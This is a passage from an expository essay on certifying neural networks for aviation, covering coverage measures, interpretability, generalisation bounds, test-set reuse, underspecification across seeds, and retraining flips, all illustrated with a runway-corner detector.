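In experiments by Pei and colleagues, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the code but activated at most about a third of the neurons. The new measure, the share of neurons activated, therefore at least distinguished small test sets from large ones. Pei and colleagues then searched for inputs that activated new neurons and made similar networks disagree, and found thousands of errors. On some altered road images, for example, a driving network would have steered towards a guard rail.

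Those errors were real, but they don't show that neuron coverage is a good measure of a test set, because the search for disagreements may have been responsible for finding most of them. Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested the measure in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020). They took existing methods for generating images that fool a network and added a term that rewarded activating more neurons. Higher coverage went with fewer detected errors, images that looked less natural, and predictions that were more concentrated on particular classes.

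This is probably because neurons are a poor counterpart to lines of code. If a line never runs, the tests provide no evidence about it. A neuron that has fired once may still contribute to an error when it fires more strongly or together with others. Because ordinary images may not activate some neurons, a search that tries to activate them all tends to produce images that a camera would not.

Researchers have since tried richer measures. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (Yuanyuan Yuan and colleagues, 2023) measured how the outputs of a whole layer are distributed, and found that this measure tracked the diversity of a test set and helped to find errors. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (Zohreh Aghababaeyan and colleagues, 2023) measured how varied the images were, without looking at the tested network's neurons. One of its measures was much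 better than the existing coverage criteria at indicating which test sets would reveal faults, and faster to compute.

Amin Abbasishahkoo and colleagues report the most encouraging result for coverage in *TEASMA* (2024). For each network, they fitted a separate formula relating a test set's score to the share of faults it reveals. Several kinds of score then predicted fault detection well, including one based on how unusual the test inputs are compared with the training data. The need to fit a new formula for each network suggests that a fixed target such as "90% coverage" has no general meaning. The method may still be practical for developers who can do this calibration.

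Structural coverage also helps developers find code that serves no requirement, which a neuron coverage measure couldn't do even if it predicted faults perfectly. When tests miss a line in the gear warning, the developers check which requirement the line serves and delete it if it serves none. They can't usefully do this for a neuron that tests miss in the detector, because they don't know which requirement any of the neurons serves.

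### Coverage of the operating conditions

To check that verification of the trained model is complete, EASA asks for coverage of the requirements and a performance evaluation that covers all pairs of ODD parameters, rather than relying on neuron coverage. In ordinary pairwise testing, covering all pairs means that every combination of values of any two parameters appears in at least one test. The runway developer's seven parameters give only 509 such combinations, so a few thousand test images could easily include them all.

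The glare that worries the runway developer occurs only when the sun is low, the aircraft is flying towards it and the runway is wet. A test set can cover every pair of these conditions without including any images of glare. For example, it could include a wet runway with a low sun behind the aircraft, a wet runway with a high sun ahead, and a dry runway with a low sun ahead.

Covering every combination of values for any three parameters would guarantee such an image. There are 4,013 of these combinations and each image covers 35, so this is demanding but feasible. One image per combination would still give little information about how often the detector fails under that combination. The example also depends on somebody listing the sun's direction as a parameter. If a theory predicted which conditions interact in a given network, testers would know which triples to concentrate on. For now,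 they must rely on experience with cameras and runways.

### Interpretability as a substitute for traceability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. If they succeeded, developers could add the missing trace links after training, whatever the reasons for the original design. EASA already expects some explanation of a model's behaviour during development, partly to reduce the risk of unintended functions.

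Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heatmaps, which highlight the pixels that most affected an output. A heatmap might show that the runway detector was following the approach lights and ignoring the runway. But Julius Adebayo and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some popular methods produce much the same heatmap after researchers replace the network's weights with random ones. Like code coverage, such a heatmap can't be evidence about what the weights do, because it hardly changes when the weights change.

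Studies of individual neurons have come closer to a trace link. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), Nick Cammarata and colleagues explained how a group of neurons in an image network detects curves, and understood the mechanism well enough to set the weights of a working imitation by hand. But few parts of a network have such a clear function. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so there is often no single function to link them to.

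More recently, researchers have therefore looked for other units. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a substitute for parts of a language model out of features, units that respond to fewer things than neurons do. They traced which features led to a particular answer. When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before it answered "Austin", and replacing that feature with features for another state changed the answer to that state's capital. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each explanation also covers only one prompt, whereas a trace link in the gear warning holds for every height.

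A team at Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that a standard method for extracting features was worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar data. The team gave this line of research a lower priority as a result.

Designing a network so that people can understand it may work better. Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the weights in small language models to be zero (*Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, 2025). For simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of closing quotation mark, they could isolate a small group of connections that did the job. The model could still do the task when they disabled the rest of the network, but failed when they disabled that group. Such a group is a fairly good approximation of a trace link, and it gives the developer a reason for a design choice that an assessor can check. However, sparse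 models are less capable for their size, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them understandable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

A detector the size of the runway developer's would be near that limit, though results for language models may not carry over to images. The developer would also need links in both directions. Finding a mechanism that detects corners is enough to show that the network contains one, but showing that it contains nothing unrequested requires accounting for all the other weights, which none of these methods has done for a network of practical size. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that where full insight into a model isn't possible, applicants should expect to add other safety measures to deal with the remaining risk.

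## Generalisation guarantees and what testing can show

### Why a bound would help

The detector will meet images in service that nobody tested, however carefully testers cover the operating conditions. Suppose an image counts as an error if the detector places any corner more than five pixels from its true position. If the detector gets 1% of its training images wrong and would get 4% of new images wrong, its generalisation gap is three percentage points. The developer can find the 1% by counting errors but has to infer the 4%.

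A generalisation bound limits the gap with a stated probability. EASA writes it as

P(G < ε) > 1 − δ

where G is the gap, ε is the largest gap the applicant will tolerate, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because the training images happened to be unusual.

Some bounds depend on the architecture, and a tight one would provide much of what a design theory would. The runway developer could compare an 18-layer network with a 50-layer one before training either, calculate how many images each would need, and give the results to the safety engineers. The engineers could then trace the choice of 50 layers to a permitted error rate. EASA asks applicants for quantifiable generalisation bounds in objective LM-04, and asks them to check those bounds on the test data in LM-14.

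### The VC bound

As an example under LM-04, EASA prints a bound that goes back to a 1971 paper by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis:

G < √( (d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n )

Here n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension of the model family, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. Straight lines on a chart have a VC dimension of three. Lines can split three points in all eight ways, provided the points aren't in a row, but no set of four points can be split in all sixteen ways. The perceptron failed on the four corners of a square for this reason. With 10,000 examples, the bound for straight lines is about five percentage points.

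A network's VC dimension grows with the number of weights and layers, so the bound does depend on the design, but the VC dimension becomes very large. With a VC dimension of 100,000 and a million examples, ln(2n/d) is about 3, the numerator is about 300,000, and the gap could be as large as 0.55. A detector with a training error of 1% might then have a true error of 56%. Reducing the gap to 0.01 would take about 12 billion examples. Relaxing the confidence level would not help, because ln(1/δ) is only 3 at 95% confidence and 14 at 99.9999%. The runway developer, with perhaps 8,000 training images and tens of millions of weights, can't get a useful figure from the formula.

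EASA acknowledges that for large models such as neural networks, generalisation bounds are often too large unless the applicant has an unreasonable amount of training data, though it hopes for tighter ones. It also expected help from the MLEAP project, which it had commissioned from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis.

The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) reports experiments with several generalisation bounds, first on a small image task and then on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding dents and lightning damage on aircraft, and advising drones how to avoid collisions. Some bounds gave precise values for moderately sized networks, but the results for deep networks were inconclusive. The bounds also behaved differently across architectures, so a conclusion about one method was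 hard to extend to others. The consortium warns that some measures based on the size of the weights correlate negatively with generalisation. A developer who relied on such a measure would tend to choose a design that generalises worse.

### Networks that can fit random labels

In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues published an experiment that explains why bounds like this fail. They gave the CIFAR-10 training photographs random labels and trained standard image networks on them. The networks reached zero training error, but on new photographs they could only guess, which with ten classes means an error of about 90%. Networks of the same design trained on the true labels classified most new photographs correctly.

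Any bound that depends only on the design and the number of examples gives the same value for the runs with true and random labels. To be correct for the random labels, it must allow a gap of at least 90 points, which makes it useless for the true labels. A useful bound must therefore also depend on the labels or on the trained network. The no-free-lunch theorem similarly implies that a design theory needs information about the problem.

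Classical statistics also predicts that test error falls and then rises as a model grows. A model that is too simple makes the same errors whatever data it learns from, which statisticians call bias, while one that is too flexible changes greatly from one training set to another, which they call variance. EASA's advice in LM-07 to choose a model family of moderate complexity follows this reasoning.

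As a network grows, its test error often falls, rises and then falls again. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to this pattern, called double descent, in 2019. The error peaks at about the size where the model can only just fit its training data. Suppose we fit 20 noisy measurements with a formula that has 20 adjustable coefficients. Only one choice of coefficients gives a curve through every point, and that curve usually swings wildly between them. With 200 coefficients, infinitely many choices fit every point, and the standard method picks the one with the smallest coefficients, which tends to swing less. Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in deep networks. They also found cases in which a network trained on more examples did worse, because extra data moves the peak towards larger models.

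A developer who stopped enlarging the network when its validation error began to rise would miss the second descent. LM-07 doesn't require stopping there, since EASA accepts that developers usually select the model with the lowest validation error, but its theoretical advice gives no reliable way to find the right size in advance. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) attributes the effect to well-chosen inductive biases and mentions later work that produced curves with any number of peaks.

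### Bounds based on compression

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, replies that none of this requires a new theory. He reproduces both effects with simple models. One is a polynomial with powers up to 150 and a penalty that increases with the power. It fits simple data with a simple curve, but it can also fit pure noise. Wilson argues that such a model has a soft inductive bias, because it favours simple solutions without ruling out complicated ones. He calls the bias-variance "trade-off" a misnomer, since such a model can have both low bias and low variance.

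According to Wilson, theorists have had suitable bounds for decades. In one of them, C is the number of bits needed to store the trained network in a code fixed in advance:

true error ≤ training error + √( (C · ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

There are few short files, so a short file is unlikely to fit thousands of examples by luck. This bound can distinguish Zhang's two runs. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels with ten classes must contain at least 166,000 bits of information about them, and the formula then bounds the gap at 107 points, which is vacuous. A network that has learned a real pattern can be stored in a much shorter file. Wilson cites a bound of this type that limits the CIFAR-10 error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6%, with at least 95% probability.

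With the runway developer's 8,000 images, a gap of ten points at 95% confidence limits C to only about 211 bits, or 26 bytes, enough for a short phrase. The developer may treat the borrowed ImageNet weights as part of the code, because the approach images did not influence them, but the file must still record every change that training made to those weights.

The architecture affects this bound, since some designs lead to more compressible networks than others. Wilson reports that larger models often compress better after training, but he calls the reason an open question. The developer therefore learns C only by training the network and compressing it, and so can't use the bound to choose a design in advance.

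A bound can also be non-vacuous and still be very weak. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives one for GPT-2 Small, an early language model that predicts the next token from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits, the model's measured loss is 7.37, and the bound is 14.84. A loss of 14.84 bits is equivalent to guessing at random among about 29,000 tokens instead of 50,000. With 32,000 calibration examples instead of 200,000, the bound is higher than the loss from random guessing.

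Another approach uses algorithmic stability, which measures how much the trained model could change if one training example were different. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm, 2026) uses formal methods to compute a region that contains every set of weights training could reach, and derives a bound from the region's size. The method works on problems ranging from toy datasets to the final classification layers of large language models. The analysis would be more plausible for the runway detector if the developer froze the borrowed ResNet-50 and trained only the new last layer, because only about 16,000 weights would change. However, the method bounds the expected gap, an average over possible training sets, so it gives no separate guarantee for the detector installed on the aircraft.

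### Bounds that leave out the network

Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, object that compression bounds apply to the compressed network, not the original, and propose a bound for the original. To calculate it, they divide the space of images into 200 regions, count the training images in each, and add a term based on the counts to the training error. They assume that the examples are independent draws from one source, that the loss has a maximum, and that nobody used the network or its training data to choose the regions.

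For 30 published networks trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million images, every error bound was below 100% at a stated confidence of at least 95%. One large vision transformer had a test error of 20.3%, and its bound was 40.1% with randomly placed regions and 30.0% with regions based on a held-out dataset. With fewer than roughly 10,000 examples, the bound is vacuous and wouldn't help a developer.

The results with random regions have a striking feature.

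| Network | Training error | Test error | Bound | Bound minus training error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer (ViT L 16 V1) | 3.47% | 20.34% | 40.12% | 36.65 points |
| ConvNeXt Large | 3.85% | 15.59% | 40.50% | 36.65 points |
| RegNet Y 128GF, fully retrained | 5.57% | 11.77% | 42.22% | 36.65 points |
| ResNet-50 V1 | 13.12% | 23.87% | 49.77% | 36.65 points |

The last column is the same for all 30 networks because the added term depends only on the data. The bound therefore ranks networks by training error, and it puts the vision transformer ahead of the RegNet even though the RegNet makes far fewer errors on new images.

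The theorem itself is also open to doubt. A program could store every training image with its label and give a wrong answer for any other image. Its training error would be zero and its true error practically 100%, but the formula would limit the true error to 36.65%. Than and Phan say that the theorem covers models that depend on the training data, so it seems to need a further condition that excludes such a program. The problem may be a step in the proof that treats the trained network as fixed and then averages over the possible networks. Once we know which network training produced, the training examples no longer behave like fresh random draws.

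*Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports tighter error bounds for five small networks trained on 60,000 examples. Older bounds based on the weights ranged from 148% to 947%, the new ones ranged from 8.8% to 10.3%, and the test errors were about 1% to 3%. But each new bound is exactly 8.70 percentage points above the training error, whether the network has 100,000 weights or four million. Here too, an assessor should ask what condition rules out the memorising program. Even if both bounds are valid, neither could help a developer choose between architectures with equal training errors.

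### Testing on fresh images

A developer can get a much tighter guarantee by setting aside images and using them only once, after training. The network is then fixed before it meets them, so each image is like a toss of the same biased coin. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 gives

true error ≤ measured error + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

where n is now the number of test images. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, the added term is 1.2 percentage points. The formula doesn't contain the number of weights or layers, and it would hold equally well for a network of any design, or for the memorising program. EASA points applicants towards bounds from the testing phase until better ones are available, and notes that they need a large test set in addition to the training set.

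The margin is often smaller in practice, because Hoeffding's formula must hold for every possible error rate. If the detector gets 100 of the 10,000 images wrong, an exact calculation puts the true error at no more than about 1.2%, which is 0.2 percentage points above the measured 1%.

An applicant who claims a gap of at most one point under LM-04 must check it under LM-14 with a test set large enough to detect a gap of that size. Given the result above, such a test set would support a guarantee without the LM-04 bound. A bound based on the network's design would mainly be useful for predicting performance before training or for carrying evidence over from one design to another. A test result applies only to the network tested, so a retrained detector needs a new test.

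### The cost of choosing by trial

The margin of 1.2 points is valid only if the test images played no part in choosing the design. Suppose the developer instead trains 1,000 designs, runs all of them on the 10,000 test images and keeps the best. One of the thousand may have won partly by luck, so the guarantee has to hold for all of them at once. For k designs, the added term becomes

√( ln(k/δ) / 2n )

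which is 2.2 points for 1,000 designs. For all 19,683 combinations in the runway developer's table, it would be 2.5 points. To get back to 1.2 points with 1,000 designs, the developer would need about 33,000 test images instead of 10,000.

This penalty results directly from choosing a design by trial. A developer with a theory that picked out one design could test that design once. Without a theory, the developer can avoid the penalty by choosing on a separate validation set, but has to collect extra images for it. If the chosen detector then fails its final test, the developer has to change it and test again, and EASA warns that this may invalidate the test set and require a new one. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, likewise say that developers must carefully control any evaluation of several models on the test set, or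 they may invalidate the guarantees.

Even a small amount of feedback from a test set can widen the margin of a guarantee. Suppose a developer tests ten detectors in a row, learning only whether each one passed and using that result to design the next. Each result leads to one of two revisions, so there are 1,023 detectors that the developer might have tested along the way. A guarantee that covers all of them has the same margin as one for about 1,000 designs chosen in advance, although the developer trained only ten. To calculate the margin, an assessor therefore needs a record of every use of the test set, including the failures.

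### Failures too rare to test for

A detector that makes no errors in a test may still have a small error rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So a detector that gets all 10,000 test images right may still fail on as many as three images in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an approach with 1,800 images would have at least one error about 42% of the time if errors were independent.

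The same rule gives the amount of failure-free operation that would be needed to demonstrate that the detector meets the ceilings for aircraft systems, if its failure alone could cause the effect that each ceiling covers.

| Level | Ceiling, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Continuous operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 342,000 years |
| B | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
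| C | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| D | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |

A small fleet could reach the level D figure in weeks and the level C figure in a few years. At level A, a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 300 years, and a single failure would extend the test.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They calculated that a program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without one, if we know nothing else about it.

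Both papers were about conventional software, so the missing theory of network design didn't create this problem, but it does remove one of the usual ways around it. The landing-gear warning's engineers know from its code that two tests near 500 feet also cover the other heights. In Littlewood and Strigini's terms, this is prior evidence, and it allows a stronger conclusion from the same number of hours. The runway developer has much less prior evidence, and a theory that predicted how large a network's worst errors could be would provide some.

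Simulation is another way to collect hours. Three billion hours at ten images a second is about 10¹⁴ images. If one processor could create and check 10,000 images a second, a thousand processors would finish in about four months. The calculation would then show that the detector almost never fails on simulated images. How well this result applied to real flights would depend on how closely the simulator matched them.

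### Whether the test data match the flights

All the guarantees in this section assume that the test images and the images in service are independent draws from the same source. Images from an aircraft's video are not independent. Suppose the 10,000 test images come from 200 approaches, with 50 images from each, and the detector tends to get all the images from an approach right or all of them wrong. The test then contains only 200 independent trials, and Hoeffding's margin grows from 1.2 points to 8.7.

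The second part can fail without anyone noticing. For example, glare from a wet runway lowered the detector's score by only 0.1 points because it appeared in one test image in 1,000. At an airport where pilots often land towards the evening sun after rain, glare might appear in one image in 50 and lower the score by two points. No calculation on the test set would reveal this, because the test set accurately samples a different mix of flights. Cima and colleagues therefore consider it essential to monitor the detector's inputs in service and check that they fit the distribution identified during development.

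In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Benjamin Recht and colleagues measured how much a small mismatch in test data can affect accuracy. They built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original collection procedures as closely as they could, and ran published networks on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The networks kept nearly the same ranking, and those with the best old scores did not lose more than the others, so the team concluded that the drop probably came from slightly harder images rather than from years of reusing the old test sets. For ImageNet's 50,000 original test images, Hoeffding's margin for chance error at 95% confidence is about half a point, and the drop on ImageNet was at least 20 times that.

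## Equal test scores, different behaviour: underspecification and retraining

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose the runway developer trains the same 50-layer network twice, changing only the random seed, and each detector places all four corners within five pixels on 96% of the test images. The first detector finds the corners from the painted runway markings, while the second uses the surrounding terrain, such as the line where the tarmac meets the grass. Both methods work on the test images because these show clean paint and green countryside. But the first detector misplaces corners at an airport with worn paint, and the second does so at a desert airport. The developer will install one of them without knowing that they differ.

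In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first posted in 2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models may behave differently in use.

Overfitting is easier to detect than underspecification. An overfitted detector does well on its training images and worse on new ones, so the test set reveals the problem. The two detectors have the same error on new images, so a guarantee calculated from the test set applies equally to both.

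A data shift is a change in conditions, such as when an airline adds desert airports to its routes. The shift is the same for both detectors, but only one fails because they already differed before it. The requirement may also be incomplete. If the ODD never mentioned worn paint, validation engineers can add it, but neither detector will change until somebody collects images of worn paint and retrains it on them.

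D'Amour and colleagues also distinguish underspecification from structural failures, in which a model scores better by relying on the wrong cue. If every runway in the training and test images had a hangar beside the threshold, a detector that used the hangar could outscore one that didn't, and nearly every seed would produce a detector that relied on it. With underspecification, some seeds may produce detectors that can handle worn paint, but the ordinary test can't distinguish them from the others.

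### Networks that differ only in their seed

To measure the effect, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different seeds. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. They then ran the copies on stress tests, which are test sets that probe a particular weakness. On pixelated photographs, the standard deviation rose to about 2.4 points.

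The networks' individual answers differed much more than their scores. On average, a pair of these networks gave different answers for 16.0% of the ordinary ImageNet test images. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects taken from odd angles and in odd places, they disagreed on 50.9%. The networks got most ObjectNet images wrong, so many of those disagreements were between two wrong answers.

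The team found similar effects in medicine. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs differed more in performance on images from a type of camera absent from their training data. Ten networks for classifying skin conditions differed more on some skin types than on the whole test set. Ten networks per task are too few to measure these effects precisely. The team also fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, and found that copies with similar scores differed in how much they relied on gender stereotypes about occupations.

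Thomas McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen reported a starker example in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019). They trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and all of them scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. They then tested the copies on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence doesn't follow from the first. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%.

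### Newer measurements

*On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) examines certified robustness, a property that matters directly for safety. It is the share of test images for which a program can prove that no pixel change up to a given size alters the network's answer. Le and Cao trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, stopping each one when it reached 99.4% accuracy. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, but their certified robustness to pixel changes of up to 0.007 averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. Ten networks trained to detect frost in pictures of Mars had standard deviations of 0.198 points in accuracy and up to 11.8 points in certified robustness.

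The 28.9-point spread overstates how different the networks are. Raising the pixel change from 0.007 to 0.008 lowered the average robustness from 54.3% to 22.3%, so a small difference in what a network tolerates makes a large difference to its score. At that rate, a 29-point spread means that the networks' tolerance varied by roughly 14%. An assessor would still want to know about a variation of that size, which the accuracy scores did not reveal.

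A developer might train several networks and keep the most robust. Le and Cao tested this idea by splitting their 100 test images into halves. For the digits, networks that did well on one half also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 0.97. For the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 0.31, so results on one half would have been a weak guide for choosing the best network on the other.

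When training data are scarce, the seed can change even the ordinary test score. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), researchers adapted a vision-language model to detect objects from a few examples, using three seeds on each of eight datasets. The standard deviation across seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. Small test sets did not explain this, since the dataset with 500 test images had one of the largest spreads and the one with 34 had the smallest. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed when fine-tuning a language model changed its score by about twice the sampling error of a 1,000-question test. Repeating the training reveals this kind of variation, but the difference between the two runway detectors appears only when someone tests them on worn paint.

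*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) simulated comparisons of medical-imaging models and found that researchers comparing designs need stronger evidence once they allow for seed variation.

### Evidence that the effect is small or removable

Other results are more reassuring. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten seeds at each of five sizes of language model, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and found training largely stable. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and both had sudden spikes in the loss, which a developer could spot during training.

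The models agreed less on individual answers. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and found that it settled at about 0.5. On questions with four equally common answers, two models from the same recipe would then choose the same option about 62% of the time.

Keller Jordan argued in 2023 that differences in accuracy between seeds mostly reflect which images happen to be in the test set. As Le and Cao report, he found that seeds with above-average accuracy on one test set did no better than others on a second, with a correlation of 3.1%. If so, the runway developer gains little by choosing the seed with the best average score. However, Jordan's result concerns new images of the same kind, so it is little evidence of how well a detector will perform on worn paint.

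A design choice can sometimes remove the problem. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compared networks with built-in rotational symmetry and ordinary networks on a simulated task of pushing a T-shaped block. The ordinary networks performed worse at orientations absent from training, while the symmetric ones did not. The difference appeared across five pairs of networks, each with its own seeds, so it came from the architecture. No such symmetry relates clean paint to worn paint, so the runway developer needs images of worn paint.

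### A skin-cancer classifier and violet ink

Dermatologists often mark suspicious moles with violet ink. In a 2019 study in JAMA Dermatology, Julia Winkler and colleagues tested how the ink affected a neural network already approved for sale as an aid to detecting melanoma. The network wrongly flagged 17 of 107 harmless moles when they had no ink beside them and 58 when they did. When the researchers cropped the pictures to remove the ink, it flagged three.

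The network had passed the tests required for sale but failed under an ordinary clinical practice, a problem discovered in a study rather than through harm to a patient. It probably failed because ink appeared more often beside melanomas in the training images. D'Amour and colleagues class the case as a structural failure because a network trained on such images gains accuracy by using the ink. Winkler's team didn't retrain the network with another architecture or seed, so the study provides no evidence that a design choice caused the failure. Better training images would probably have helped more than a different number of layers.

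### Predictions that flip after retraining

Underspecification also affects updates, because each time a developer retrains a network, training may produce a different one of the many models that score about equally well. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (Watson-Daniels, du Pin Calmon and colleagues, 2024) uses this set of models to estimate how many predictions an update will change.

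The changes that matter most for safety are negative flips, cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as

NFR = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

*Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (Ricci, Biondi and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate for an ImageNet network retrained to recognise additional categories. With ordinary retraining, 9.15% of predictions on the original categories flipped from right to wrong. The method that reduced flips the most used the old network as one of two teachers for the new one. With that method, the old and new networks had almost the same error on the original categories, 25.55% and 25.46%. Those figures imply the following counts for every 10,000 images.

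| | New network right | New network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old network right | 6,843 | 602 |
| Old network wrong | 611 | 1,944 |

The total number of errors fell by nine, but the classifications of 1,213 images changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A developer who compared only the two error rates would have concluded that almost nothing had changed. Much of the old behaviour still survived. If the two networks had made their errors independently, about 1,900 images would have gone from right to wrong, instead of 602.

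Language models show the same pattern. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the new version was only slightly better than the old one. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied five updates that raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 points. The old versions had solved between 121 and 296 problems in a set of short programming problems, depending on the model, and the new versions failed 17 to 40 of the problems the old ones had solved. One model correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth before an update and chose the howler monkey after it.

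Sheng and Lu tried to predict which answers would flip, using the new model's confidence and several measures of how far the two versions differed, but none worked best across all tasks and updates. They also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This produced a clear net gain in only one of the three examples they discuss, because the old model also gave wrong answers where the new one would have been right. Preventing flips altogether may be impossible. *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* (2023) found that, on small datasets, they couldn't be eliminated even between successive passes over the data in a single training run.

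### What retraining does to the evidence

After an edit to the gear warning, trace links show which tests to repeat. The developer of the runway network has no such links between weights and behaviour, and so cannot tell which tests to repeat after retraining. A new seed or a wider layer can introduce errors, and adding 500 images of snow can introduce errors in conditions without snow.

After retraining, the ODD and the review of the labels remain valid if the detector's task hasn't changed. If the architecture is also the same, most of the checks on the flight code remain valid too, because the program does the same arithmetic with different weights. But everything engineers measured on the old weights is in doubt, including the error rate, the results for each operating condition and the record of flights without a failure.

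Suppose the old and new detectors each get 400 of 10,000 test images wrong, but 150 of the new detector's errors are on images that the old one handled correctly. The developer should compare the results image by image and examine those 150. If they are scattered across conditions, the new detector may be as safe as the old. If 120 of them show approaches at dusk, the update has created a weakness that isn't visible in the total error count. This comparison takes little effort, but it can't detect changes in behaviour under conditions that are missing from the test images. To find those, testers would need a theory that predicts which inputs a given change affects.

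### EASA's objective on stability

EASA addresses part of this problem in objective LM-11, which asks applicants to analyse the stability of the learning algorithm. The guidance lists replaced data points, added noise and labelling errors as possible causes of instability. Applicants may also consider random initialisation, the optimisation method and hyperparameter tuning. LM-12 concerns the stability of the finished network, meaning whether its output stays steady when, for example, sensor noise disturbs its input.

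LM-11 is also separate from LM-07, which requires reproducible training. Recording the seed lets the runway developer produce the same detector again from the same data and software, but that isn't enough for LM-07. EASA links reproducibility to low variance, so the developer should also estimate the variance of the model family, for instance by training on resampled data. Neither step shows how much the result depends on the seed, so for LM-11 the developer might train ten detectors with different seeds and compare them.

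The objective doesn't specify a minimum number of runs, what to compare across them, or how much the results may vary. If the developer reports only that the average errors of the ten detectors lie between 3.9 and 4.1 pixels, training will look stable even if five of them depend on paint and five on terrain. The analysis is much more informative if the developer also reports the spread for each operating condition and the number of images on which the detectors disagree. Testers can also use those images to see where the training data don't determine the answer.

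### Approving retraining in advance

Medical device regulators have had to deal with frequent retraining sooner than aviation authorities. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes the plan covers without a new application for each one.

The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended modifications, explain how they will be developed, validated and implemented, and assess their impact. The guidance covers devices on all three of the FDA's main routes to market. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a modification still needs a new submission.

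The FDA published a draft of the guidance in April 2023. According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024), the final version published in December 2024 was largely consistent with the draft. The FDA issued the present version in August 2025, and its website still listed that version as final in February 2026.

An equivalent plan for the runway detector might allow the developer to add images from new airports every six months and retrain the same architecture. Each new version would have to meet the five-pixel requirement separately in rain, at dusk and on worn paint, and produce fewer than an agreed number of negative flips. If it failed either test, the old version would remain in service.

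Such a plan doesn't require anyone to explain why the network has 50 layers. The regulator approves a procedure and a set of tests, and the developer accepts that some retrained versions will fail them. The tests therefore have to distinguish between models that score the same on the ordinary test set. If the plan required only 96% accuracy on the original images, the developer could, without a new application, replace a detector that relies on terrain with one that relies on paint.

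## Formal proof about a trained network

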